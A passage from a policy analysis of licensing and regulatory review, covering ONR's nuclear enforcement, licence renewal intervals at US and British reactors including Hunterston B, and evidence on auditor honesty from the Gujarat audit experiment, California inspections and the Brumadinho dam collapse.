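An uncertain licensee also has reason to write too much, since a longer safety case seems less likely to be rejected. In 2025 the British government asked a taskforce to find ways of speeding up nuclear projects. *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), an article by ONR in Innovation News Network, reports that the taskforce found that safety cases had grown in volume and complexity and that regulation involved more process than the risks warranted. The UK government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs* also reports the taskforce's complaint that the system favoured process over safe outcomes. Because its job was to make approvals faster, the taskforce was likely to look harder for excess than for gaps. But ONR has since published revised guidance meant to make safety cases clearer and more proportionate, which supports part of the criticism.

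Inspectors can also turn a goal into a prescription through habit. To decide whether arrangements are adequate, they compare them with "relevant good practice", which includes published guidance and industry standards. If an inspector treats such a standard as compulsory, the licensee loses the freedom the condition was supposed to give it. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) describes a new ONR policy, which emphasises that the law does not prescribe relevant good practice and explains how inspectors may draw on it.

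Prescriptive conditions suit hazards that are well understood and similar across operators. Where plants differ, goals work better, provided that both the regulator and the operator can tell whether a goal has been met. If neither can, the operator will produce a long document that gives little assurance of safety.

### From advice to revocation

ONR's inspectors use a written procedure, the Enforcement Management Model, to decide how severely to respond when a licensee fails to meet requirements. ONR inherited the model from HSE in 2014 and revised it because, according to ONR (2019), the original was inadequate for nuclear and radiological problems.

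ONR inspectors sample a licensee's documents, look at the plant and rate compliance with each condition. When they inspected Cyclife, a waste company about to start up a cutting facility, they rated conditions 21, 22 and 23 green, meaning adequate. The mildest responses are advice and a poor rating. If an inspector is not satisfied, ONR can add hold points, replace an informal arrangement with a primary power or refuse consent for the next step. It can direct the licensee to stop a particular job or shut down a plant, and a licensee that breaches a primary power can be prosecuted. ONR may change the licence conditions at any time, and its most severe response is to revoke the licence. If the danger is serious enough, condition 31 allows ONR to order a shutdown without trying milder measures first.

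Refusing consent is a strong sanction because the activity has already stopped. In ONR's *reactor 7 periodic shutdown S13R7* (2025), an inspector recommended letting a reactor at the Heysham 2 power station restart after planned maintenance. The reactor could not start up or earn anything until ONR consented, so the operator had to satisfy the regulator, whereas a regulator that wants to shut down a running reactor has to act first. But a regulator can refuse consent only when the licensee needs it, and a reactor may run for a long time between maintenance shutdowns.

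Revocation is much less useful as a punishment, because a nuclear site remains dangerous after it loses its licence. ONR can still issue directions about radiation there, but its guide describes these as weaker and less flexible than licence conditions. ONR therefore discourages revoking a licence while the danger remains. The licensee usually asks for revocation itself, generally after cleaning up the site.

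Replacing a bad operator is also difficult. A company cannot transfer its licence, so a new operator must apply for its own. ONR expects the new operator to keep most of the existing staff, at least at first, because they know the plant.

The public may also depend on the activity. The UK government's *10th CNS uk national report*, on nuclear safety, lists nine operating reactors at five sites, all run by EDF Energy. Closing a site to punish EDF would also reduce the public's electricity supply, and EDF knows this. Malaysia faced the same problem with Lynas.

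A small penalty can deter a licensee more than a large one that the regulator is reluctant to use. Suppose losing its licence would cost a company 1,000, but the company expects this after only one in a hundred serious breaches. The expected penalty for a serious breach is then 10. If the regulator instead delayed restarts after half of all serious breaches, at a cost of 50 each time, the expected penalty would be 25.

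### Approvals that ONR decided it did not need

A regulator can also have too many formal controls. In ONR's *PR-01653 Withdrawal of formal permissioning of Site Emergency Plans* (2025), an inspector recommended ending formal approval of emergency plans under 15 site licences, mostly for closed reactors and low-level waste sites. ONR's predecessor had required each site to submit its main emergency plan for approval, so even small later amendments needed one or more specialists, a site or project inspector, a senior reviewer and a director's signature.

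The inspector called this disproportionate because an accident at these sites has very little potential to release radiation beyond the site boundary. The licensees must still have adequate emergency arrangements. ONR would continue to visit the sites, typically once a quarter, watch their emergency exercises and inspect their compliance with condition 11. It could also bring back formal approval by issuing a new specification. A second ONR report, *PR-01908 Withdrawal of Nuclear Maintenance Schedule Preface Approvals* (2025), dealt with old controls on maintenance documents at nine closed power stations.

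The hazard justifies the change to the emergency plans better than the legal argument does. The IAEA's emergency standard requires an operator to submit its plan to the regulator "for approval". The inspector pointed out that the IAEA defines approval as any form of consent from the regulator, and judged that ONR's visits, exercises and inspections would satisfy the standard. This reading is loose, because visiting a site every three months is not obviously a form of consent to its plan.

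Ending approvals at closed sites reduces safety very little, but regulators can apply the same reasoning to plants that are still running. ONR's *Review of regulation under Licence Condition 23* had already ended the practice of approving every change to approved operating rules at EDF's working reactors. ONR kept approval only for the changes with the highest nuclear safety significance. Inspectors can then spend less time on trivial changes and more on serious ones, but it becomes more important to classify each change correctly, because a change in a lower category may no longer need approval.

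ONR now has further reason to cut formal controls. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ONR is reviewing its processes for ways to streamline decisions, as part of a government programme due to finish by the end of 2027. By September 2026, only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant progress, according to an assessment that Wangmo reports, and some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. ONR needs a clear idea of how much risk is acceptable before its review can identify which approvals are disproportionate.

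## How long should a licence last before it is reviewed?

The length of a licence largely determines how often the licensee has to ask the regulator for permission. A plant can become dangerous between reviews if they are too rare, but reviewing too often takes up the regulator's specialists' time on plants that have hardly changed. Regulators set the interval in three main ways.

| Design | Example | Time before the next review | What happens to the activity |
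|---|---|---|---|
| Licence that expires | US power reactors | 40 years at first, then 20 years per renewal | It must stop unless the operator applies for renewal |
| Open-ended licence with periodic safety reviews | British nuclear sites | Set by the licensee's arrangements or by ONR | It continues unless the regulator intervenes |
| Review triggered by a new technical standard | Industrial permits under the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive | Within four years of the new standard | It continues while the regulator revises the permit |

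Lynas's current licence combines expiry with periodic review, since it runs for ten years with a review after five.

The choice of design matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Doubt then counts against an operator whose licence is about to expire, as it does against a first-time applicant, but favours an operator with an open-ended licence. When a new standard triggers the review, the operator has to show that it meets the standard or protects people and the environment equally well, though it keeps its permit in the meantime.

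### American reactors and the renewal rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a power reactor for up to 40 years and can then renew the licence 20 years at a time. Eurasia Review's *Point Beach Units Cleared For 80 Years Of Operation* describes two reactors in Wisconsin that began commercial operation in 1970 and 1973. The NRC renewed their licences in 2005 and has since renewed them again, until 2050 and 2053. A second renewal focuses on how the operator manages the plant's ageing.

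In July 2026 the NRC proposed lengthening reactor licence renewals from 20 years to 40, as part of a wider update to power plant licensing. According to ANS's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, the NRC reasoned that most American reactors already run beyond 40 years under renewed licences and follow approved programmes for managing ageing.

One 40-year renewal takes a reactor to the same age as two 20-year renewals, so its main effect would be to remove the review at year 60. Good experience between years 40 and 60 is only weak evidence about years 60 to 80. Reviews have also become quicker, which reduces the benefit of holding fewer. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reports that the NRC reviewed renewals for the Hatch and Robinson plants in 12 months or less. The NRC expected to publish its final rule in December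 2026.

An American power reactor's licence can also outlast its expiry date. Under the federal regulation *Effect of timely renewal application* (eCFR), if the operator files a sufficient renewal application at least five years before that date, the licence does not expire while the application is pending. This arrangement, known as timely renewal, rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law on how federal agencies make decisions (Power Magazine, *NRC*).

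Indian Point, a plant in New York State with two working reactors, relied on this rule. Its owner, Entergy, applied for renewal in April 2007. Unit 2's licence was due to expire in September 2013 and unit 3's in December 2015, according to NRC's *Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit Nos. 2 and 3*, but the Commission did not decide until September 2018. The rule allowed unit 2 to run for almost five years past its original end date, and unit 3 for almost three. Westfair Online reported that unit 2 was the first American power reactor to pass its expiry date, and that the plant supplied about a quarter of the electricity for New York City and neighbouring Westchester County.

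The NRC's staff published their safety evaluation in 2009 and final environmental statement in 2010, but issued supplements to both until 2018. The NRC changed the review schedule at least eight times. TMIA's *NRC Renews Operating Licenses for Indian Point Nuclear Power Plant* gives the new end dates as April 2024 and April 2025. The extensions were about half the 20 years Entergy had requested. By the time the NRC decided, unit 2 had already used almost five of its roughly ten and a half extra years.

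Timely renewal is fair to an operator that applies on time, because otherwise a slow regulator could close a plant without ever finding it unsafe. But it also makes an expiring licence much less strict. The reactor can keep running past the end date while questions remain unresolved, so the operator gains from every further delay.

In November 2026, the NRC published a rule that sets deadlines for its hearings. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* reports that contested licence renewals will generally follow a 12-month schedule. The rule covers proceedings announced from 3 December 2026. Faster decisions should shorten the time a reactor runs on an old licence, but they also give opponents less time to show that something is wrong.

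The rate at which a regulator refuses renewals is a poor measure of how strict it is. The NRC approved all the renewals described here, but an operator that expects a refusal, or an expensive repair, can close its plant instead of applying. The regulator can also demand changes during the review or grant a shorter term. Few refusals could therefore mean either that the reviews are lax or that they are demanding enough to deter weak applications.

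### Open-ended licences

A British nuclear site licence has no end date. Condition 15 requires the licensee to review and reassess its safety cases periodically, but sets no interval. ONR can direct the licensee to carry out a review and can set its subject, deadline and frequency.

One site can have several reviews on different cycles. Springfields, a nuclear fuel factory, has short-term reviews every one to three years as well as longer-term ones. Because the site also stores dangerous chemicals, Britain's rules on major accidents require another review every five years. The 2023 review led ONR to ask for more work on the consequences of a hydrogen accident.

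ONR's *Fire & Explosion Hazards Inspection* reports that when inspectors followed this up in July 2024, the company had added the hydrogen accident to its emergency plan and briefed its staff. However, it had not rehearsed the response and had no formal guidance for a leak at the hydrogen compound. The inspectors judged its compliance with the major accident rules adequate and raised an issue to check the missing guidance later. If ONR had waited for the next five-yearly review, the gap could have lasted until 2028.

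An open-ended licence depends heavily on what inspectors do between reviews. ONR has more control over reactors, because under condition 30 it can withhold consent for a restart after a periodic shutdown. The operator then needs new permission to run the reactor after each of these shutdowns, even if the site licence lasts indefinitely.

### Reviews triggered by a new standard

A fixed interval can be badly timed for an industry whose technology is changing. A regulator might review a plant a year before a better way of cleaning its emissions becomes available, and then not review it again for a decade. The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive ties the review to the technology instead. When officials publish new conclusions on the "best available techniques" for an industry, regulators have four years to update existing permits to match. England's Environment Agency still applies the directive's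 review requirement.

At Marchwood Treatment Works, a waste plant run by Veolia, the process took almost twice as long. Environment Agency's *Permitting Decisions* (2026) gives the dates:

- August 2018: the new conclusions on waste treatment appear.
- November 2021: the agency asks Veolia whether the plant meets them.
- February 2022: Veolia replies.
- August 2022: the four years run out.
- August 2025 to March 2026: Veolia answers further questions.
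- June 2026: the agency issues the revised permit.

For each standard that the plant did not meet, the agency allowed Veolia to say how and when it would comply, explain why the standard did not apply, justify an alternative that gave equal protection, or stop the activity. Veolia could also ask for an exemption from an emission limit.

The review did change the permit. The agency stopped the plant from treating about two dozen types of waste, including waste containing mercury, because they did not suit its treatment process, though it could still store them. The agency also found that the plant treated waste in open tanks or in tanks that vented to the atmosphere, and set conditions requiring improvements. But by then the plant had run under its old permit for almost four years after the deadline. Marchwood may not be typical, but it shows that a trigger can start a review without ensuring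 that it is finished on time.

### Hunterston B

The interval between reviews can become very short when a hazard is visibly growing, as it did at Hunterston B, a nuclear power station in Scotland run by EDF. Each of its two reactors had a core of about 3,000 graphite bricks, which formed channels for the fuel and for the control rods that drop into the core to stop the chain reaction. Years of radiation make graphite shrink and crack. If enough bricks cracked, the channels could distort and a control rod could stick, particularly in an earthquake.

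EDF's safety case allowed 350 cracked bricks in normal operation and claimed that the core could tolerate 700, which gave a margin in case the forecasts were wrong. In March 2018 an inspection of reactor 3 found that it had passed the limit of 350, and EDF kept it shut down. EDF's *Hunterston B Update* (2018) said that cracks were appearing at "a slightly higher rate than modelled". According to ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020), the forecasts had not allowed for the possibility that one cracked brick could crack its neighbours.

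The safety case also limited how much energy the reactor's fuel could produce, measured in terawatt-days (TWd). A year at 80% power produced slightly under 0.5 TWd. Reactor 3 had reached 16.19 TWd of its 16.7 TWd limit when it shut down. If that had been the only limit, the reactor could have run for about another year with more cracks than its safety case allowed.

ONR then let the reactors run for a few months at a time:

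| Permission | Reactor | Limit (TWd) | Approximate running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 4 | 16.025 | 4 months |
| August 2020 | 3 | 16.425 | 6 months |
| September 2020 | 4 | 16.25 | 6 months |
| April 2021 | 3 | 16.7 | 6 months, then removal of the fuel |
| April 2021 | 4 | 16.52 | 6 months, then removal of the fuel |

ONR set these limits in terawatt-days because graphite ages with the reactor's use rather than with the passage of time. ONR said in *Hunterston B Reactor 4* (2019) that the reactor's longer-term condition was uncertain and that EDF would have to justify any further operation. Its later permissions for reactor 4 were also each for a limited period (ONR, 2020; ONR, 2021).

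Reactor 4 was easier to assess because it had fewer cracks, and four months of running would not take it past the condition inspectors had already seen in reactor 3. No British reactor of this type was in a worse condition than reactor 3, so ONR could not look at another core to see what would happen next, and had to rely more heavily on forecasts for reactor 3.

ONR's *Graphite structural integrity assessment* (2020) gives the forecasts for reactor 3, which EDF made deliberately pessimistic by using a 99.9% confidence level.

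| Condition of the bricks | At restart | After 6 months | After 12 months | Level judged tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any full-length crack | 570 | 781 | 943 | 1,331 |
| Two or more full-length cracks | 38 | 49 | 68 | 300 |

The bricks with two or more cracks matter more, because a brick with one narrow crack behaves much like an intact one. EDF estimated that a severe earthquake, expected once in 10,000 years, could add as many as 100 bricks with multiple cracks. That would bring their total after six months to about 150, still well below 300.

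On these figures EDF could have asked for a year, but the inspector supported a six-month limit because the forecasts were based on too few observations. Nobody had yet seen a brick with three or more cracks in these reactors. EDF expected up to 9 such bricks after six months, while statisticians at the Health and Safety Laboratory, whom ONR had hired to make a separate forecast, expected up to 24. The two forecasts for the total number of cracked bricks differed by only 21.

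Critics objected that EDF was raising the limits as the damage grew. It had increased the tolerable number of cracked bricks from 700 to 1,331 while the reactor was shut down. One critic, Holmes, told the Scottish news site The Ferret that there was "a lot at stake if the experts are wrong again".

This was a reasonable worry, because a regulator that raises the limit whenever a plant reaches it imposes no real limit. But EDF had added the missing type of cracking to its forecasts, and ONR's advisers had independently checked the forecasts. The inspector also made EDF provide substantial new evidence about earthquakes, and warned that its method was "approaching its limit of viability". ONR accepted the higher limit, but gave EDF only six months before it had to make its case again.

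The short permissions were burdensome. ONR (2020) said that its work on reactor 3 had taken more than two years, and the reactor was idle for 29 months before it ran for about six months. The usual worry that short terms discourage investment mattered less here because both reactors were near the end of their lives.

### Calculating the longest interval

Hunterston suggests a general rule. The interval between reviews, plus the time the regulator needs to carry out a review and act on it, must be shorter than the time in which the hazard could use up its safety margin.

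For a hazard that grows by doubling, the rule becomes a short formula. Suppose that the hazard doubles every *D* months. After *t* months it is 2^(*t*/*D*) times its present size. If the plant can tolerate a hazard *M* times as large as today's, the margin runs out when 2^(*t*/*D*) equals *M*, which happens after *D* × log₂(*M*) months. The term log₂(*M*) is simply the number of doublings that the margin allows, so a margin of 8 allows three. If the regulator needs *R* months to review and act, then:

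interval < *D* × log₂(*M*) − *R*

The next table uses an invented hazard that doubles every six months.

| Margin (*M*) | Months until the margin runs out | Interval limit if review and action take 3 months | Interval limit if they take 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 months | none is short enough |
| 4 | 12 | 9 months | none is short enough |
| 8 | 18 | 15 months | 6 months |
| 16 | 24 | 21 months | 12 months |

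Extra margin adds little time. An operator gains only six months by strengthening its plant to withstand 16 times the present hazard instead of 8 times, whereas a regulator gains nine months by cutting its review from 12 months to 3.

Mistakes about the growth rate can matter more than mistakes about the margin. If the margin is 16 but the hazard actually doubles every three months, the 24 months shrink to 12. If the growth rate is right but the true margin is only 8, they shrink to 18. The two mistakes shorten the period equally when the estimated margin is 4, and below that the mistake about the margin shortens it more.

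The Hunterston forecasts provide a rough check on the formula. EDF forecast that the number of bricks with two or more cracks would rise from 38 to 68 over 12 months of running, which implies a doubling time of about 14 months. Setting aside 100 of the 300 tolerable cases for an earthquake leaves 200, about 5.3 times the starting number, so the margin would last about 34 months. ONR's statisticians expected a rise from 25 to 75, which implies a doubling time of under eight months and a margin of about 23 months.

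ONR allowed six months, about a quarter of the shorter estimate. That was cautious but sensible, because the two forecasts implied such different growth rates and EDF's previous forecast had been wrong. The formula gives an upper limit on the interval, and the regulator should stay further below it when the evidence is limited.

ONR could also spend two years on its review without using up any of the margin, because reactor 3 was shut down. EDF reinspected some channels to check that the core had stayed stable. At Indian Point, by contrast, the reactors could run during a review that took more than 11 years from application to decision. A hazard that could use up its margin in that time would have done so before the regulator decided, unless inspectors had caught it separately. Any regulator that lets an activity continue during a review should therefore count the whole review in *R*, including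 delays and appeals. If the result is zero or less, the activity has to stop during the review.

The formula is no help where a hazard is not growing. A stable plant may still need a review because engineers have learned something new about it or found a better way to protect people. In those cases, a review triggered by a new standard is more useful than one held on a fixed date.

### Dangers that a review does not consider

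Frequent reviews help only if they cover the right dangers. Inspectors had been counting cracks in Hunterston's reactors for years before 2018, and ONR had tied the permitted running time to the inspection results, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. But the forecasters assumed that a cracked brick would not crack its neighbours. Repeating the forecast every month would have repeated this mistake, which only an inspection of the core itself exposed.

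EDF later found two more errors in its earthquake analysis. Its model of the core did not adequately capture how the building would rock, and some joints between bricks could be up to 45% weaker than it had assumed. ONR had permitted reactor 4 to restart in 2019, before EDF corrected these assumptions in the case for reactor 3. That permission lasted only four months, so EDF soon had to make a new case anyway. Under a 20-year renewal, the regulator would have had to decide whether the errors were serious enough to reopen the licence.

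Inspectors found a similar gap at Springfields in 2024. In its nuclear fire assessment, the company considered each possible fault separately and did not examine a fire that spread and disabled several safety systems at once. Second licence renewals in the United States may also miss dangers unrelated to ageing, such as a newly estimated local flood risk, unless the NRC deals with them in some other way.

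A regulator can reduce this problem by using new evidence as soon as it arrives. In January 2020, while ONR was still assessing the case for reactor 3, EDF inspected reactor 4 and collected more data on cracking. The inspector asked EDF to rerun its forecasts for reactor 3 with the new data. The estimated number of bricks already cracked in the core rose from 505 to 570, while the number forecast to have two or more cracks after six months fell from 71 to 49.

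## How reliable are independent reviewers?

At Hunterston, ONR hired statisticians to make a separate forecast of the cracking, so it did not have to rely on EDF's. Few regulators can pay for a second analysis of everything a licensee submits, so they also depend on reviewers who work for someone else, often the licensee. Both arrangements are called independent review, but they are not equally reliable.

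### Five kinds of reviewer

| Reviewer | Who appoints and pays | Who usually reads the findings first |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's own expert | The regulator | The regulator |
| Consultant hired by the licensee | The licensee | The licensee |
| Panel named by government | The government | The minister |
| Peers from the same industry | Other operators, or an association of them | The operator under review |
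| Safety committee inside the licensee | The licensee | The licensee's managers |

The regulator's experts can demand documents, visit the site and compare one operator with another. But they only have time to look at a sample, and they may be slow to find fault with something their own office has already approved. ONR's habit of not commenting on draft safety cases is partly a defence against this reluctance.

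A consultant hired by the licensee may see more of the plant than an official does, because the client wants the report finished. But the consultant also wants to be hired again, and so has reason to overlook anything that would make the client choose someone else. Regulators sometimes order a licensee to hire outside assessors, as at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, but the order alone does not remove the conflict of interest. Opponents of a plant can create the opposite bias when they pay for a review, so the Oeko-Institut's finding that radon from the Lynas plant posed a negligible risk is more persuasive than its criticisms of the plant. The finding went against the interests of the campaigners who had commissioned the review.

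A licensee can't choose the members of a government panel, but the government does, and it also sets their question and deadline. Malaysia's 2018 committee on Lynas, for example, had only six weeks. Such panels also disband after reporting, so they don't see whether anyone follows their advice.

Peer reviewers from other companies know how people really do the work, including the shortcuts. Staff may speak more frankly to a fellow engineer who has no power to fine them. But a reviewer whose own plant will be reviewed next has a reason to be lenient, and may not notice a bad habit that the whole industry shares.

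An internal safety committee sees a proposal earliest, when it is still easy to change, but most of its members depend on the company for their careers. The British rules on independent members and on sending ONR the minutes are meant to compensate for that dependence.

These are motives, and a conscientious engineer may resist them. One experiment has measured unusually well how much they matter in practice.

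### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, set up a scheme requiring factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Most plants in the scheme's second tier, which were highly polluting but not the worst, chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

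The scheme had safeguards against conflicts of interest. An audit team could take on no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator recertified teams every two years and could strike off auditors whose reports proved inaccurate. Nobody involved thought the system worked. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out, but factories paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

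Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved about half of them to new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it.
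- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat tests. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

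Late in the second year, the colleges also tested a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the plants' auditors. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each system with the actual pollution from the same chimneys and pipes.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The pattern was clearest for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but repeat tests found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, and the repeat tests found 59%. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to put it just under the limit, where it passes without looking suspiciously low.

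The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeat tests.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. This is perhaps the most useful result for anyone designing a licence, because it means that the old system itself gave firms reasons to please their clients. Striking off the worst auditors would not have removed those reasons for the rest.

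The value of a conditional licence depends on its catch rate, the share of flaws that its checks find, and these results also give a rough idea of that rate. Under the old rules, the repeat tests found that about 44% of readings were over the limit. Auditors reported only about 15.5%, or 35% of the true number. If the same share of readings broke the limit at plants under the new rules, auditors there reported about 88% of them. The invented activity in the earlier worked example had a break-even catch rate of about 47%, so a regulator should grant it a licence if its reviewers are like Gujarat's new auditors, but not if they are like the old ones. This assumes that somebody acts on every violation an auditor reports.

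### What happened to the pollution

The regulator in Gujarat did not act on every violation, and this affected how the factories responded. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all the improvement was in wastewater, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

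Better reviewers changed behaviour only where a bad report was likely to lead to a penalty. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, but plants moderately over the legal limit changed little, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator applied penalties. When inspectors found a plant polluting at up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities less than 10% of the time. Above ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time.

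The estimate of 0.21 depends partly on a few heavily polluting plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. They had reason to keep those readings, since those plants had records of violations, but the average effect is less certain than the effect on honesty.

Each year, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants submitted no audit, despite the threat of closure, and the new rules did not clearly change this. The results suggest that these plants included especially dirty ones. A review can't reveal problems that a licensee never reports, so the penalty for a missing report has to be at least as severe as the penalty for an unfavourable one.

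The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they called these numbers far from definitive. They also warned that two years may be too short to judge the scheme, because auditors and the engineers who check them could start colluding later.

### Random inspections in California

Gujarat's auditors had no power to punish anyone. A study from California covers government safety inspectors, who were closer to the regulator. The effect of inspections is normally hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had accidents. Injuries at these workplaces often fall the next year even without a visit, because the previous year was unusually bad.

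*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this problem by using inspections that California had assigned at random. It compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not selected. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms later had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs than the others. The average cost per injury was therefore about 19% lower, which suggests that inspections prevented some serious injuries.

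The researchers found no damage to the businesses' sales, credit ratings, employment or survival. Scientific American's *Job Killer?* reports their estimate that extending random inspections to the whole country would save about $6 billion. That figure depends on firms everywhere responding as the Californian ones did.

The study compared inspection with no inspection, so it does not show whether a private auditor would have done worse. It does show that outside inspection can reduce harm, and not only improve the paperwork, when the licensee neither chooses nor pays the inspector. A 9% reduction in injuries is worth having, but most injuries still happened.

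### Why neither study settles the question for rare disasters

Both studies measured frequent events. A factory discharges wastewater every day, and 818 workplaces produce enough injuries to compare. But a licence for a dam or a reactor is mainly meant to prevent an event that most sites never have.

Suppose that researchers repeated the Gujarat experiment with 473 dams. If each dam had a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing in any year, the chance of no collapses in two years would be 91%. If poor reviews made every dam ten times more likely to collapse, that chance would still be 39%. Two years without a collapse would therefore be very weak evidence that the reviewers were any good.

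The repeat tests would also be much less useful. An engineer who measures the same wastewater ten days later learns roughly what the auditor should have found, but reassessing a dam produces a second opinion, which may rest on the same mistaken theory as the first. Nobody can pay a bonus for accuracy, either, when the correct answer may not be known for fifty years, if ever.

Re-checking only a sample of reviews also works less well for a single large hazard. An auditor in Gujarat who invented results on ten visits, each with a 20% chance of a repeat test, had an 89% chance of facing at least one. If a dam needs only one certificate, the same rate leaves an 80% chance that nobody checks that certificate. The regulator therefore has to re-examine every review of such a site.

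### The Brumadinho dam

The dam near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, held waste from an iron ore mine owned by Vale. It collapsed on 25 January 2019, and about 12 million cubic metres of waste poured over the mine's buildings and the communities below. The collapse killed 270 people. Brazilian accounts often give 272, which includes two unborn children.

Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had declared the dam stable. iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) explains that a mine owner must give Brazil's mining agency such a declaration twice a year or stop operations. As written, this rule is strict, much like a recurring hold point. It also meant that a reviewer who refused to sign would halt part of the client's business, so the reviewer was under far more pressure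 than in Gujarat.

Prosecutors in Minas Gerais say that the declaration was false and that TÜV SÜD's staff knew it. They cite internal emails from May 2018 that they say show employees giving in to pressure from Vale. According to Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026), the victims' lawsuit cites messages from the same month, in which staff worried about losing Vale's contracts if they refused to certify its dams. The prosecutors also say that other certifiers had already pointed out risks at Brumadinho.

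The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022), which regulates financial markets, made related claims against Vale. It alleged that the company had manipulated dam safety audits since 2016 and obtained fraudulent certificates. A case record kept by NYU Law includes the allegation that Vale removed auditors who threatened its ability to get the declarations. Vale denied the charges (Insurance Journal, *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety*, 2022) but agreed in March 2023 to pay $55.9 million to settle them, so the allegations never went to trial.

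TÜV SÜD rejects the accusations. In Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026), the company says that qualified engineers followed Brazilian law and technical standards, that the dam was stable when they certified it, and that the German parent took no part. It points out that authorities inspected the dam in November 2018, two months before the collapse, and found no safety problem. It argues that nobody has conclusively shown that its certificate caused the collapse.

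The courts have been slow to resolve this. In a Munich case that began in 2019, 1,456 relatives and survivors and two municipalities are suing TÜV SÜD for more than €600 million. The court heard expert evidence in May 2026 and began hearing three of the company's engineers on 2 December, but iG does not expect a ruling before 2027. A separate criminal complaint in Germany may run out of time. In Brazil, a criminal trial over the disaster is under way, and a court has banned TÜV SÜD from issuing new reports in the country.

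An older case gives reviewers little reason to fear punishment. Another Brazilian dam, at Mariana, collapsed in 2015 and killed 19 people. Radio Temblor's *Brasil. Condena penal sin precedentes en el caso de Mariana* reports that an appeal court convicted the mining company Samarco and three of its managers in September 2026, almost eleven years later. The court upheld the acquittal of VogBR, the consultancy that prosecutors had accused over the dam's stability certificate. Either side can still appeal. The court may well have been right about VogBR, but a penalty this slow and uncertain can't do much to outweigh a reviewer's fear of losing a client next month.

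The lesson of Brumadinho about reviewers depends on whose account is true. If the prosecutors are right, the reviewer knew about the danger and kept quiet because the client was paying it, as in Gujarat but with far worse results. If TÜV SÜD is right, competent engineers applied the accepted methods, officials also looked at the dam, and it collapsed anyway. In that case the methods or the standards were at fault, and having someone else pay the reviewer would not have saved anyone.

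### Appointment

The evidence is strongest against letting a licensee choose its reviewer and replace it at will. Compulsory rotation doesn't help much if the next firm also wants the work. Gujarat's old audit system had compulsory rotation, limits on workload and the threat of decertification, and auditors still falsified results on a large scale.

Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

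Assigning reviewers at random requires enough qualified firms. Gujarat had enough, since more wanted to join the scheme than it could use. But a country may have only a few people who can assess a particular kind of dam, and most of them may have worked for its owner. Reviewers also need time to learn a complicated site, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where the work is complex. Where random assignment isn't practical, the regulator could still choose the reviewer from a short list and require the licensee to report any dismissal and the reason for it. If the SEC's allegation about removed auditors was correct, this reporting requirement would have alerted Brazil's regulator.

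### Pay

Who controls the reviewer's payment matters more than whose money it is. If a regulator pays reviewers from a levy on licensees, the licensees bear the cost but cannot withhold the fee. The fee also has to cover the work, since an auditor who receives 24,000 rupees for a job that costs 40,000 loses money by doing it properly.

Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little in Gujarat. The researchers point out that without repeat tests, an auditor could simply keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. Bonuses for accuracy look more promising. Reported pollution fell during the first year, then rose sharply at the start of the second, when the bonuses began. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because every auditor under the new rules became eligible for bonuses at the same time, so some other change at that time could explain the rise.

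The experiment tested its four changes together, so its results do not show how much each one contributed. A regulator that copies only the cheapest change has no experimental evidence that it will work alone.

### Access

Neither study varied how much reviewers could see, so the case for better access rests on reasoning and examples. Under both systems, auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution-control equipment for the visit and switch it off afterwards. This is a good reason to make some visits unannounced.

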